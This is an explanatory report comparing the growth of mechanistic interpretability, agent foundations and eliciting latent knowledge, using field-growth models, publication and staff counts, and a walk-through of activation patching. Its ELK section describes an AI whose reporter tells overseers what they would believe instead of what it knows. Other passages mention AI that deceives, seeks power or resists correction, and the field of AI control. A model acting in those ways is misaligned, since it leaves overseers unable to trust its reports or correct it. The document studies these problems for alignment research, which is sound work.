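# Why mechanistic interpretability reached critical mass while agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge did not

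## What the three research programmes study

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, including future systems more capable than any human. This report covers three areas of alignment research. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network to explain its behaviour. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, beliefs, decisions and agency are, aiming for results that apply to any capable AI. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, even when humans cannot check the report. Each area began with a handful of committed people, but for reasons that are not obvious, mechanistic interpretability has grown into a large field while agent foundations and ELK have stayed small.

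### Mechanistic interpretability

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The *weights*, or parameters, are numbers learned during training. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, adjusts them over many examples to improve the outputs, and they stay fixed after training. The *activations* are the intermediate results for one particular input. A *neuron* is a single unit whose activation is high for some inputs and low for others. Neurons form layers, and each layer computes from the one before. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which adds *attention heads*. At each word of a text, an attention head computes how relevant every earlier word is and carries information forward from the relevant ones. A large model has billions of weights, and no programmer chose them, so its developers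 can inspect every number and still not know how the model arrives at an answer.

To find the part of a network that carries out a behaviour, researchers identify particular neurons or attention heads and the connections between them, state what each contributes, and show that the behaviour depends on them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method as decomposing the network into parts, hypothesising what each part does, and testing the hypothesis, then starting again if it fails. They distinguish mechanistic work, which aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, from older interpretability work that aimed to explain why a model made one particular decision.

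The early results came from networks that classify images. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, describes a neuron that responded to cars. Researchers traced its inputs and found that it drew on wheel detectors active below the body of the car, along with other visual signals. Language models have similar mechanisms. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from Anthropic, the AI company Amodei co-founded, describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared several times and the text now ends in "Mr Du", an induction head attends to the earlier "rsley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Anthropic's more recent work describes a longer chain, which a model uses to answer a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component for "Dallas"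 activates one for "Texas", which together with one for "capital" activates one for "Austin".

Researchers can also change a component's activity and observe the effect. When Anthropic turned up the component for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model's responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is decent evidence that the researchers had labelled the component correctly.

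These cases are unusually simple. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers call this superposition. A technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, recovers combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts. Anthropic used it to find over 30 million such combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Networks can also solve problems differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that the researchers studying it understood only in retrospect.

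Chris Olah was among the first to attempt this systematically, at Google, then at OpenAI, and from 2021 at Anthropic. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), written at OpenAI, is the programme's founding text. It claims that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits recur across different models. Anthropic then moved the work from images to language. Its Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for the team's papers and notes, opened with the *Mathematical Framework* in December 2021.

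### Agent foundations

Agent foundations studies agents in general rather than particular neural networks. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers in the field argue that the standard theory of agents rests on an assumption that no real agent satisfies.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the standard theory with Alexei, who plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. The best-known formal version is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives a program of length L that computes one the weight 2^(−L) so that simpler environments count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected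 reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all of these environments, but it is itself uncomputable and larger than any environment it reasons about.

Now take Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She would like to learn about it by Bayes' rule, which for a hypothesis h and evidence e gives

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The rule only shifts probability among hypotheses Emmy already has. If the true hypothesis starts with zero probability, it stays at zero, so many of the guarantees for Bayesian reasoning require it to start with more than that. Emmy cannot easily meet this requirement, because a complete hypothesis about her world would have to include a complete description of her. That description would be as big as she is, and she would have to store it in one part of herself along with everything else.

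A rougher model would save space but wouldn't solve another problem, which is that her prediction is part of the world she is predicting. Demski and Garrabrant compare her to someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong, so even the best mapmaker couldn't draw an accurate one.

The trouble gets worse when she predicts her own choice. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action A. To work out how good A would have been, she computes the probability of an outcome B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A), or zero over zero. Using proofs instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent must take either five dollars or ten, and searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater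 than y it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If a proof of this existed, the agent would find it and take the five. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the second because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any sentence for which one can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars, and thinking longer doesn't correct the error.

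One advance is reflective oracles, a 2015 construction that lets agents reason consistently about each other by randomising wherever a paradox would otherwise arise, but the agents still need unlimited processing power. Demski and Garrabrant worry that the basic concepts are wrong and that developers will still be using them when they build something powerful. They don't expect anyone to run models like reflective oracles, or future systems to fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals".

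Because of that worry, the field wants results that hold for systems nobody has built yet. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reason that most work on aligning smarter-than-human AI cannot begin without a working design, so the work that can begin early is whatever applies to "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". They also doubt that testing will be enough. Their example is a search algorithm that was meant to make an oscillator but instead turned a circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would not have found that solution, and a system smarter than its programmers could find stranger ones. They therefore want an account of why the system should work, in addition to tests, and they compare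 this to chess. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a tree of moves was not a practical program, since the full tree is far too large, but without that description it is hard to say why any shortcut should work.

The analogy is good, but it does not show that theory has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has preceded theory in many fields. They claim only that where mistakes could be fatal, certain theoretical insights need to come before the application. No experiment on a current model directly settles whether agent foundations will supply those insights.

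The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, began the programme. It had made this kind of research its main focus by 2013 and released the agenda with six supporting papers on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The name "Agent Foundations" dates from 2016, when MIRI retitled the agenda. *Embedded Agency* later presented much the same problems as parts of a single puzzle. MIRI has since closed its agent foundations team.

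### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the ELK problem with a story. A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery that is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's main component is a *predictor*, a network that takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences, people judge which forecasts look good, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to them.

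Some plans look good only because the video still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. A plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" the diamond is gone. If the people watching the video could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

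The natural first attempt is to add a second output to the network, called a *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports the matching category. The *human simulator* uses almost none of what the predictor represents. It takes the forecast video and the actions, infers what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

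Their answers to the question about the diamond compare as follows.

| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | No | No | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera clumsily, and a person can tell | No | No | No |
| A sophisticated plan leaves a perfect fake | No reliable label | No | Yes |

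Training can use only the cases with reliable labels. In all of those cases, what the predictor represents matches what a person would believe, so the two reporters give identical answers. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how far the answers are from the labels, and both reporters have the same loss on these cases. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't change that. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the other reporter because it reproduces those mistakes.

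Harder cases do not fully break the tie. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result using what they know. A reporter that imitates a casual observer would get some of these answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates the most thorough person possible, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would do as well as the translator on these cases and would still fail on a trick that relies on physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues work through several more elaborate schemes, including ones where AI assistants expand what people can understand, and find a similar gap in each.

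None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Honest translation might be easier for a network to learn, and the report describes this as plausible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Christiano and colleagues did this work, still looks for a training method that would work in the worst case. It does so because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. This reasoning is clearly similar to MIRI's, since both groups want assurance about systems they cannot yet test.

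ELK also overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, since both seek something inside the network. But a solution to ELK would be a method for training honest reporters, and it would count as a solution even if nobody could explain how the predictor works.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report on 14 December 2021 and described it on its website as the center's first technical report. ARC has since rebuilt its agenda around a measurable goal.

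### Common beginnings

The founding groups were small. *Zoom In* has six authors, who are also listed first in the citation for *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter et al., 2020), the collection it opened. MIRI's agenda and *Embedded Agency* have two authors each, and the ELK report has three. The groups' members also belonged, to some extent, to the same circle. The bibliography of *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, includes both a 2015 paper on reflective oracles by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and others.

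The three programmes also shared a motive, which was concern that advanced AI could act against people. Amodei wants interpretability to work like a brain scan that detects a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, and he wants this before such models become too capable. Soares and Fallenstein start from the possibility of AI systems that take resources from humanity and resist correction, and Christiano and colleagues start from AI that searches for plans to fool the people in charge of it. *Embedded Agency* differs somewhat in tone because it presents its problems as intellectual puzzles, but it adds that curiosity is not the ultimate reason for choosing them.

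All three groups published mostly outside the usual academic channels. *Zoom In* came out in the online journal Distill as part of what the editors called an "experimental format", in a collection that stayed open to later additions. Anthropic released its first transformer paper with a set of YouTube videos. ARC released the ELK report as a Google document and announced it on the forum LessWrong. The follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, carries a warning that it is "not a polished product". MIRI put its technical reports on its own website, along with a version of *Embedded Agency* illustrated with cartoons. If anything, MIRI was the most conventional publisher of the three early on. A paper that built on reflective oracles appeared at an established AI conference in 2016, and MIRI's agenda was due to come out in a Springer volume.

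The programmes differed from the start. Olah worked throughout at companies that train large networks, while MIRI and ARC were independent non-profits. When *Zoom In* appeared in 2020, a forum post described the paper's specific, testable claims about neural networks as something "you might actually be able to build a field" on.

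## What critical mass is, and how far apart the three stand

Critical mass is the size above which a research field keeps growing without special outside support, because each researcher's work makes it easier for the next to join. The term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. A research field sustains its growth through recruitment, as when a researcher writes a tutorial or supervises a student and so brings in someone who would otherwise have done something else.

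Almost all research depends on somebody's money, so "special outside support" here means only money or effort that people supply because they want the field to exist, such as a donor's fellowship for someone who could not otherwise find work in it. A university post that a researcher wins against candidates from other fields doesn't count, and neither does a salary from a company that wants to use the results. Anthropic is a borderline case, because it has safety reasons for employing interpretability researchers but presumably also finds it useful to understand its own products.

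### A model with invented numbers

Take a field of N researchers. Each brings in b lasting entrants a year on average, a share d of the researchers leaves each year, and a funder pays for s further entrants. Then

yearly change in N = bN − dN + s.

The numbers below are invented to show how the model behaves, and none of them estimates a real field.

Without the funder, the field sustains itself only if b exceeds d. Suppose b = 0.10, d = 0.15 and s = 3. The field loses a net 5% of its people each year and gains three from the funder, so it levels off at 60 people, where the 5% loss equals three. Starting from 10 people, it reaches about 30 after ten years and 42 after twenty. If the subsidy ends when the field has 60 people, about 36 remain ten years later.

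Size alone is therefore weak evidence of critical mass. A subsidy of 50 entrants a year would hold the same field at 1,000 people, but the field would start to shrink when the subsidy ended. Fast growth is no better as evidence. The subsidised field grows by 25% in its first year, while a field with b = 0.16 grows by only 1% a year but does so without a subsidy. Fame matters only if it changes b or d, and a field can be famous among people who would never consider joining it.

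If b is constant, there is no critical mass, because the field's size does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. A threshold appears if b rises with N, which is plausible because a larger field has more supervisors, better shared tools and more reviewers who understand the work. If b = 0.05 + 0.001N and d stays at 0.15, the threshold is N = 100, where b equals d. Without a subsidy, a field of 60 people then loses 2.4 in a year, and a field of 150 gains 7.5.

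*Engineered critical mass* is an attempt by funders or organisers to push a field past this threshold so that they can later withdraw their support. In the model, the result depends heavily on how hard they push.

| Subsidised entrants a year | A field that starts with 10 people |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shrinks towards nothing |
| 2 | Stalls at about 28 people |
| 3 | Passes 100 people after roughly a century |
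| 10 | Passes 100 people in the twelfth year |

The hardest point comes at 50 people, where the unsubsidised field would lose 2.5 people a year, so a smaller subsidy than that never gets the field through. Timing matters too. If the funder who pays for 10 entrants a year stops after ten years, the field has 90 people and declines. After twelve years it has 109 and keeps growing, though by only one person in the first year. Organisers can also move the threshold instead of pushing the field towards it. Raising the fixed part of b from 0.05 to 0.08, or cutting d from 0.15 to 0.12, brings it down from 100 people to 70. (The model has no upper limit on growth, which is obviously unrealistic for a field that has used up its potential recruits.)

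A funder could hardly tell the two versions of the model apart by headcount. With 10 subsidised entrants a year, the field with constant b has 53 people after five years and 86 after ten, while the field with rising b has 51 and 90. But only the field with rising b can ever grow large enough to no longer need its subsidy.

### What published models of scientific fields add

The closest published work treats a new research topic like an infection. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, divided researchers into four groups. Susceptible researchers (S) could take up the topic but haven't met it, and exposed ones (E) are learning it. Infected researchers (I) publish on it and can pass it on, while recovered ones (R) have stopped publishing on it. Leaving out a term for repeated contacts, which most of their fits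 did not need, the model is

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here N is the total of all four groups, Λ is the rate at which new potential recruits appear, and β measures how effectively publishing authors pass the topic on. On average, an apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years and an author stays active for 1/γ years. The ratio R0 = β/γ is the number of people one author would recruit over a career in the field if everyone else were still susceptible. It corresponds to b/d in the invented example, where b/d = 0.10/0.15 ≈ 0.67.

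Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the growing number of authors in six fields.

| Field | Kind of work | Potential recruits at the start | β | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | Theoretical | 930 | 13.4 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | Theoretical | 14 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Quantum computing | Mixed | 11,627 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| H5N1 influenza | Mixed | 9,057 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | Mostly experimental | 30,464 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
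| Prions and scrapie | Mostly experimental | 14,262 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The theoretical fields have the highest β. The proposed explanation is that people can pick up a pencil-and-paper technique more easily than they can build a laboratory. These fields also started with the smallest pools of potential recruits, because each drew on one narrow specialty. This suggests that a theoretical field need not spread slowly, though it may have few potential recruits. The figures are only moderately reliable. All six fields had already taken off, so every R0 would be expected to exceed 1, and the fit for inflation depended much more on how fast the pool of recruits grew than on β.

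The threshold in this model is a value of the ratio R0, not a field size. If R0 is above 1 and enough people are susceptible, a field can grow from a single author, but if R0 is below 1, it fades at any size. Bettencourt and colleagues mention a version in which larger fields recruit more strongly, but only as a possible extension. Of their cases, quantum computing looks most like a field crossing a size threshold, because it grew slowly for more than twenty years and then rapidly. The model reproduces that curve when the pool of potential recruits starts growing only in 1990, and they link the rise to new algorithms and early experiments in the mid-1990s. A breakthrough can evidently produce the same curve as a size threshold.

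People also move between fields. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews a model by Bruckner, Ebeling and Scharnhorst in which each field recruits its own newcomers, loses people to retirement, and exchanges scientists with neighbouring fields. A researcher who leaves agent foundations for interpretability shrinks one field and enlarges the other without changing how many people alignment research attracts.

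The evidence is better for a threshold in how researchers collaborate. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) linked authors who had written papers together and followed the network as each of nine fields grew. A young field consists of small separate clusters. Once the average number of links per author passes a critical level, one cluster comes to contain most of the authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser take this as a sign that the field now has shared questions, concepts and methods. In their earlier work, cold fusion was the only field whose network did not become denser as authors joined.

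The number of authors at the transition was 18 for H5N1 influenza, 114 for inflation, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science. That range is too wide to give organisers a general target. A connected field could also still depend entirely on one donor. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps AI safety as a whole in the same way, and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. But it treats safety as a single community, so it can't show whether agent foundations has a connected network of its own.

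A separate literature applies the term "critical mass" to single research groups. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used the scores that British assessors gave to university departments in 2008. A group of N people has N(N−1)/2 pairs who can help each other, so they reasoned that quality per head should rise with N until the group becomes too large for everyone to work with everyone else. They estimated this breakpoint for each discipline. They define critical mass as half the breakpoint, the size above which an extra hire adds more to a group than to a very large group.

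The estimated critical mass is about 13 people for physics, 6 for applied mathematics and 2 or fewer for pure mathematics. Computer science had three different estimates (roughly 6, 16 and 25), which Kenna and Berche interpret as a sign that the field combines several disciplines with different habits. *Academic research groups* (2015), which builds on the same model, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence for the usual idea that groups below some size do poor work.

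If agent foundations resembles pure mathematics, a group of two or three may be large enough to do good research. That would not make the field self-sustaining, because a group can do excellent work for twenty years without training anyone.

### The gap in papers

The broadest count by subject covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, a neighbouring subject such as fairness or reliability, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as safety and sorted them into 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety papers. That is about 24 times as many as agent foundations, which had 27, or about 1%. ELK had no category of its own.

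Neither figure matches its research programme exactly. The interpretability category is wider than mechanistic interpretability, but some mechanistic papers may have been placed in a neighbouring class for explainable AI, whose boundary with safety the compilers call fuzzy. A larger problem is that the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears. AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, is an active area but has only 9 papers in the data. It is hard to believe that the field is only a third the size of agent foundations, as this count implies.

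The gap is much smaller when forum posts are counted too. One review of technical safety research in 2025 lists 77 outputs under reverse engineering and sparse coding, the parts of mechanistic interpretability described earlier. It lists 30 under agent foundations and three closely related agendas, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. It lists 22 under AI control. These counts are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, one reader found titles in an entry that don't seem to match any real paper, and because the list was hand-picked, it probably leaves out the most work from the agendas with the longest entries. Still, a good part of the 24 to 1 ratio seems to reflect where people publish. The review classifies work on extracting latent knowledge from models as interpretability, which has absorbed most of the experiments on ELK.

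The published summary of the conference data gives yearly totals only for safety as a whole. The best substitute for yearly figures on mechanistic interpretability is *A genealogy of AI safety*, which searched the preprint server arXiv for the field's name along with "sparse autoencoders" and "probing".

| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of all accepted papers | Preprints matching interpretability terms |
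|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 69 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 81 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 125 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 257 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 657 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | |

The 657 preprints from 2025 and the 657 conference papers from all years are separate counts that happen to be equal. The same preprint search returns almost no results for agent foundations before 2024. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes this to the name, which is much newer than the research, so a keyword search is close to useless for comparing the two fields.

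Keyword counts are unreliable even for interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Scopus database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. The 2024 figure is less than a tenth of the preprint count for that year. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers across three venues in 2025 and describes this as 3.7-fold growth. The totals depend on the database and the search terms, but all the counts show rapid growth.

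### The gap in staff

Headcounts are closer to the data required for the model. A September 2025 list of technical AI safety organisations includes 68 active organisations with an estimated 620 full-time staff. The staff estimates are based on the organisations' websites, and each organisation is assigned to only one category.

| Category | Organisations and estimated staff | Total |
|---|---|---|
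| Interpretability | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's group 12, Timaeus 8, Tegmark Group 5, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4, Simplex 2, Decode Research 2 | 122 |
| Agent foundations | Dovetail Research 5, CORAL 2, Orthogonal 1 | 8 |
| Theoretical AI safety research | Alignment Research Center 4 | 4 |

The ratio of interpretability to agent foundations researchers is about 15 to 1, but it is distorted because each organization's staff are all counted under one category. All 40 of Anthropic's listed safety staff count as interpretability researchers, though the company also does other safety work. Google DeepMind's 30 count as miscellaneous, so the total of 122 interpretability researchers leaves out the ones who work there. Without Anthropic, the total is 82 and the ratio is about 10 to 1.

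Timaeus and Simplex also count as interpretability, although both lead with mathematical theory. This classification has little effect on the size of agent foundations, since neither group belongs to it, but it does affect comparisons of experimental and theoretical alignment research. Moving their ten people to the theoretical side and adding ARC's four gives 112 people in experimental work and 22 in theoretical work, or about 5 to 1.

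The list also misses people outside the organisations it names. One critic pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The same must be true of independent researchers, who could easily double the list's count of 8 for agent foundations. MIRI is listed with 10 agent foundations staff and a closing date of 2024. Its departure cut the total from 18 to 8, though some of those people may have continued elsewhere. Interpretability would lose the same proportion only if Anthropic and Goodfire both left the field.

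These counts support a gap of roughly ten to one in paid researchers, with a wide margin of error. For ELK, we can say only that four people worked at the organisation that posed the problem, and that not all of their work was on ELK in its original form.

### Whether interpretability sustains itself

None of these sources measures b or d. Measuring them would require following individual researchers, recording who brought them into the field and checking how many still worked in it some years later. The counts show how large interpretability is and how fast it has grown, but the invented example showed that a subsidised field can be large and fast-growing and still be unable to survive without the subsidy.

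Interpretability preprints rose by 17% in 2022, 54% in 2023, 106% in 2024 and 156% in 2025. One would expect this acceleration if b rises with N, but interpretability grew roughly in line with the rest of safety research, which suggests that much of the acceleration came from something they share. *A genealogy of AI safety* also counted safety preprints of every kind, and these rose about 11-fold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability preprints rose about 9.5-fold over the same years.

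The most likely outside source of interpretability's growth is the rise of large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* describes that rise as sustaining the field, because larger and more consequential models create more pressure to understand them. On this basis, it projects 300 to 500 interpretability papers a year by 2027. This demand isn't special support, and it can sustain a field for a long time. It also doesn't require each researcher to make it easier for the next to enter, so a field could grow on outside demand without ever passing the threshold for critical mass.

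The range of employers is stronger evidence. Six of the ten interpretability organisations on the staff list date from 2024, and they include companies. *A genealogy of AI safety* records only about $1 million in grants earmarked for interpretability, compared with the $50 million investors put into Goodfire alone. The grant figure greatly understates the field's support because it leaves out company salaries and general grants that may have paid for interpretability. Still, the investment suggests demand for the results, since investors expect a return. The number of papers has also grown faster than the staff of dedicated organisations. Safety papers at the three conferences increased about 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while estimates of technical safety staff only doubled, from 300 to 600, because most of the new papers came from researchers outside those organisations.

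Interpretability has therefore probably become self-sustaining, in that it would survive the loss of any single funder. The main reason for doubt is Anthropic, which employs up to a third of the listed staff and publishes much of the work that others build on. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that the field reached a particular size and then grew by itself. No source identifies such a size, and the arrival of capable language models would explain the timing about equally well.

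Agent foundations is almost certainly not self-sustaining at present. The staff list is consistent with two explanations. The field's b may rise with its size, in which case it is below a threshold and a large enough temporary increase in funding would carry it over. Or b may stay below d at any size funders could realistically reach, in which case the same funding would produce a bigger field that shrinks once the money stops. Choosing between these explanations requires looking beyond headcounts to what determines b and d in each field, starting with how quickly a newcomer finds out whether an idea works.

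## Feedback: how soon a researcher learns that an idea is wrong

A feedback loop is the cycle from having an idea, through testing it, to learning whether it was right. Interpretability researchers often recommend their field to newcomers because its feedback loops are short. But short loops are only one kind of good feedback, and a field can have one kind without the others. Four properties matter here:

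- Speed is the time between having an idea and getting a verdict on it.
- Cost is what the verdict takes in money, computing power and experts' time.
- Decisiveness is how little room the verdict leaves for competent people to keep disagreeing.
- Relevance is how much the verdict tells researchers about their real goal, which in all three programmes is the safety of future AI systems.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one idea in twenty is good. A newcomer who can test one idea a week tests about 50 in a year and has a 92% chance of finding at least one good one. If each test takes six months, the chance is about 10%. Now suppose the weekly test passes every good idea but also one in ten bad ones. About two-thirds of the ideas that pass are then bad. And if the test measures something irrelevant to safety, even the good ideas may not help.

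### The argument that feedback explains the gap

The argument has three premises:

1. Interpretability researchers get better feedback than researchers in agent foundations or ELK.
2. Better feedback makes a field grow, because newcomers learn faster and soon have results to show, so more of them join and fewer leave.
3. This effect is large enough to explain most of the gap of roughly ten to one in paid researchers.

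Feedback plausibly helps a field grow. A newcomer whose experiment fails doesn't need a supervisor to point out the mistake, and one who gets a result in the first year has something to show an employer. In the earlier model, b rises and d falls. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that research with feedback loops makes faster progress for the same effort, and that this would hold even if human-level AI were twenty years away. That claim is about progress, though, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on recruitment. But a field evidently doesn't need its own experiments to recruit quickly, since theoretical physics topics spread faster among potential recruits than experimental ones did in the data that Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues fitted.

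Whether the effect is large enough to explain a tenfold gap depends on how much of the gap comes from money, company interest and the rise of language models. The premise that interpretability has better feedback is the one that can be checked most directly, and the answer differs between the four properties.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is a standard experiment for finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. A researcher copies a component's activations from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes.

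*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a version of it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". GPT-2 small is a language model that was already tiny by the standards of the time. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Before choosing a word, the model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how strongly the model favors the right name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

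A basic patching experiment on this task goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "After Gary and Nora arrived at the shop, Naomi handed a drink to", and save the output of every attention head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that head as usual.
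4. Compare the new logit difference with the old one. A large fall means that the head carried information about the names that the model needed.
5. Repeat this for every head, and for many sentences.

Because the two sentences differ only in their names, the experiment ignores heads that deal with grammar in general.

Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which changes only what a head passes to a chosen target without going through other heads. They started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in the late layers strongly favoured the right name. These "name movers" attended to "Mary" and seemed to copy whichever name they attended to. To test this, the researchers fed names through these heads. Over 95% of the time, the name was among the five words the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then patched the inputs to the name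 movers and found four heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Patching the inputs to those four led to heads that detect the repetition.

Next, they disabled all the name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move names to the output, had started doing so. Without that experiment, the explanation would have left out eight backup heads.

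The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, most of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed this hardest version of the test.

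This is very good feedback. Someone with basic training can run a simple experiment on a small model in minutes, and GPT-2 small is free to download. The results contradicted the researchers more than once. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single word, which makes success easy to score.

The weak point is relevance, because nobody is worried about GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues hoped that detailed knowledge of one small model would carry over to others, as studies of fruit flies do in biology. In their first look at the next larger version of GPT-2, some of the corresponding heads behaved in more complicated ways.

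### How the method changes the answer

The 87% figure depends on choices that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied those choices when they retested the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Whole heads | Single connections between components | Much higher |
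| What to put there instead | Average activations | Activations from one altered sentence | Lower |
| Where in the sentence | Only at positions outside the circuit | Every position | Lower |
| How to summarise | Average the differences, then take a percentage | Take a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. The original hypothesis specifies both connections and positions, and the test that best matched it had a median score well above 100%. This means the circuit alone produced a stronger preference for the right name than the whole model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so even when the average was good, the circuit did not match the model on many sentences.

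Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers whose exact algorithm they knew, because the weights came from a written program instead of training. Earlier work had found that three automated methods missed part of the correct circuit in these models. One connection in the correct circuit carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, while replacing it with its value from another input leaves the information intact, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first test. When Miller and colleagues used the same test for the correct circuit and the automated methods, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

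Each of these experiments gives a clear answer, but researchers had been asking slightly different questions without always realising it. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of methodological choices.

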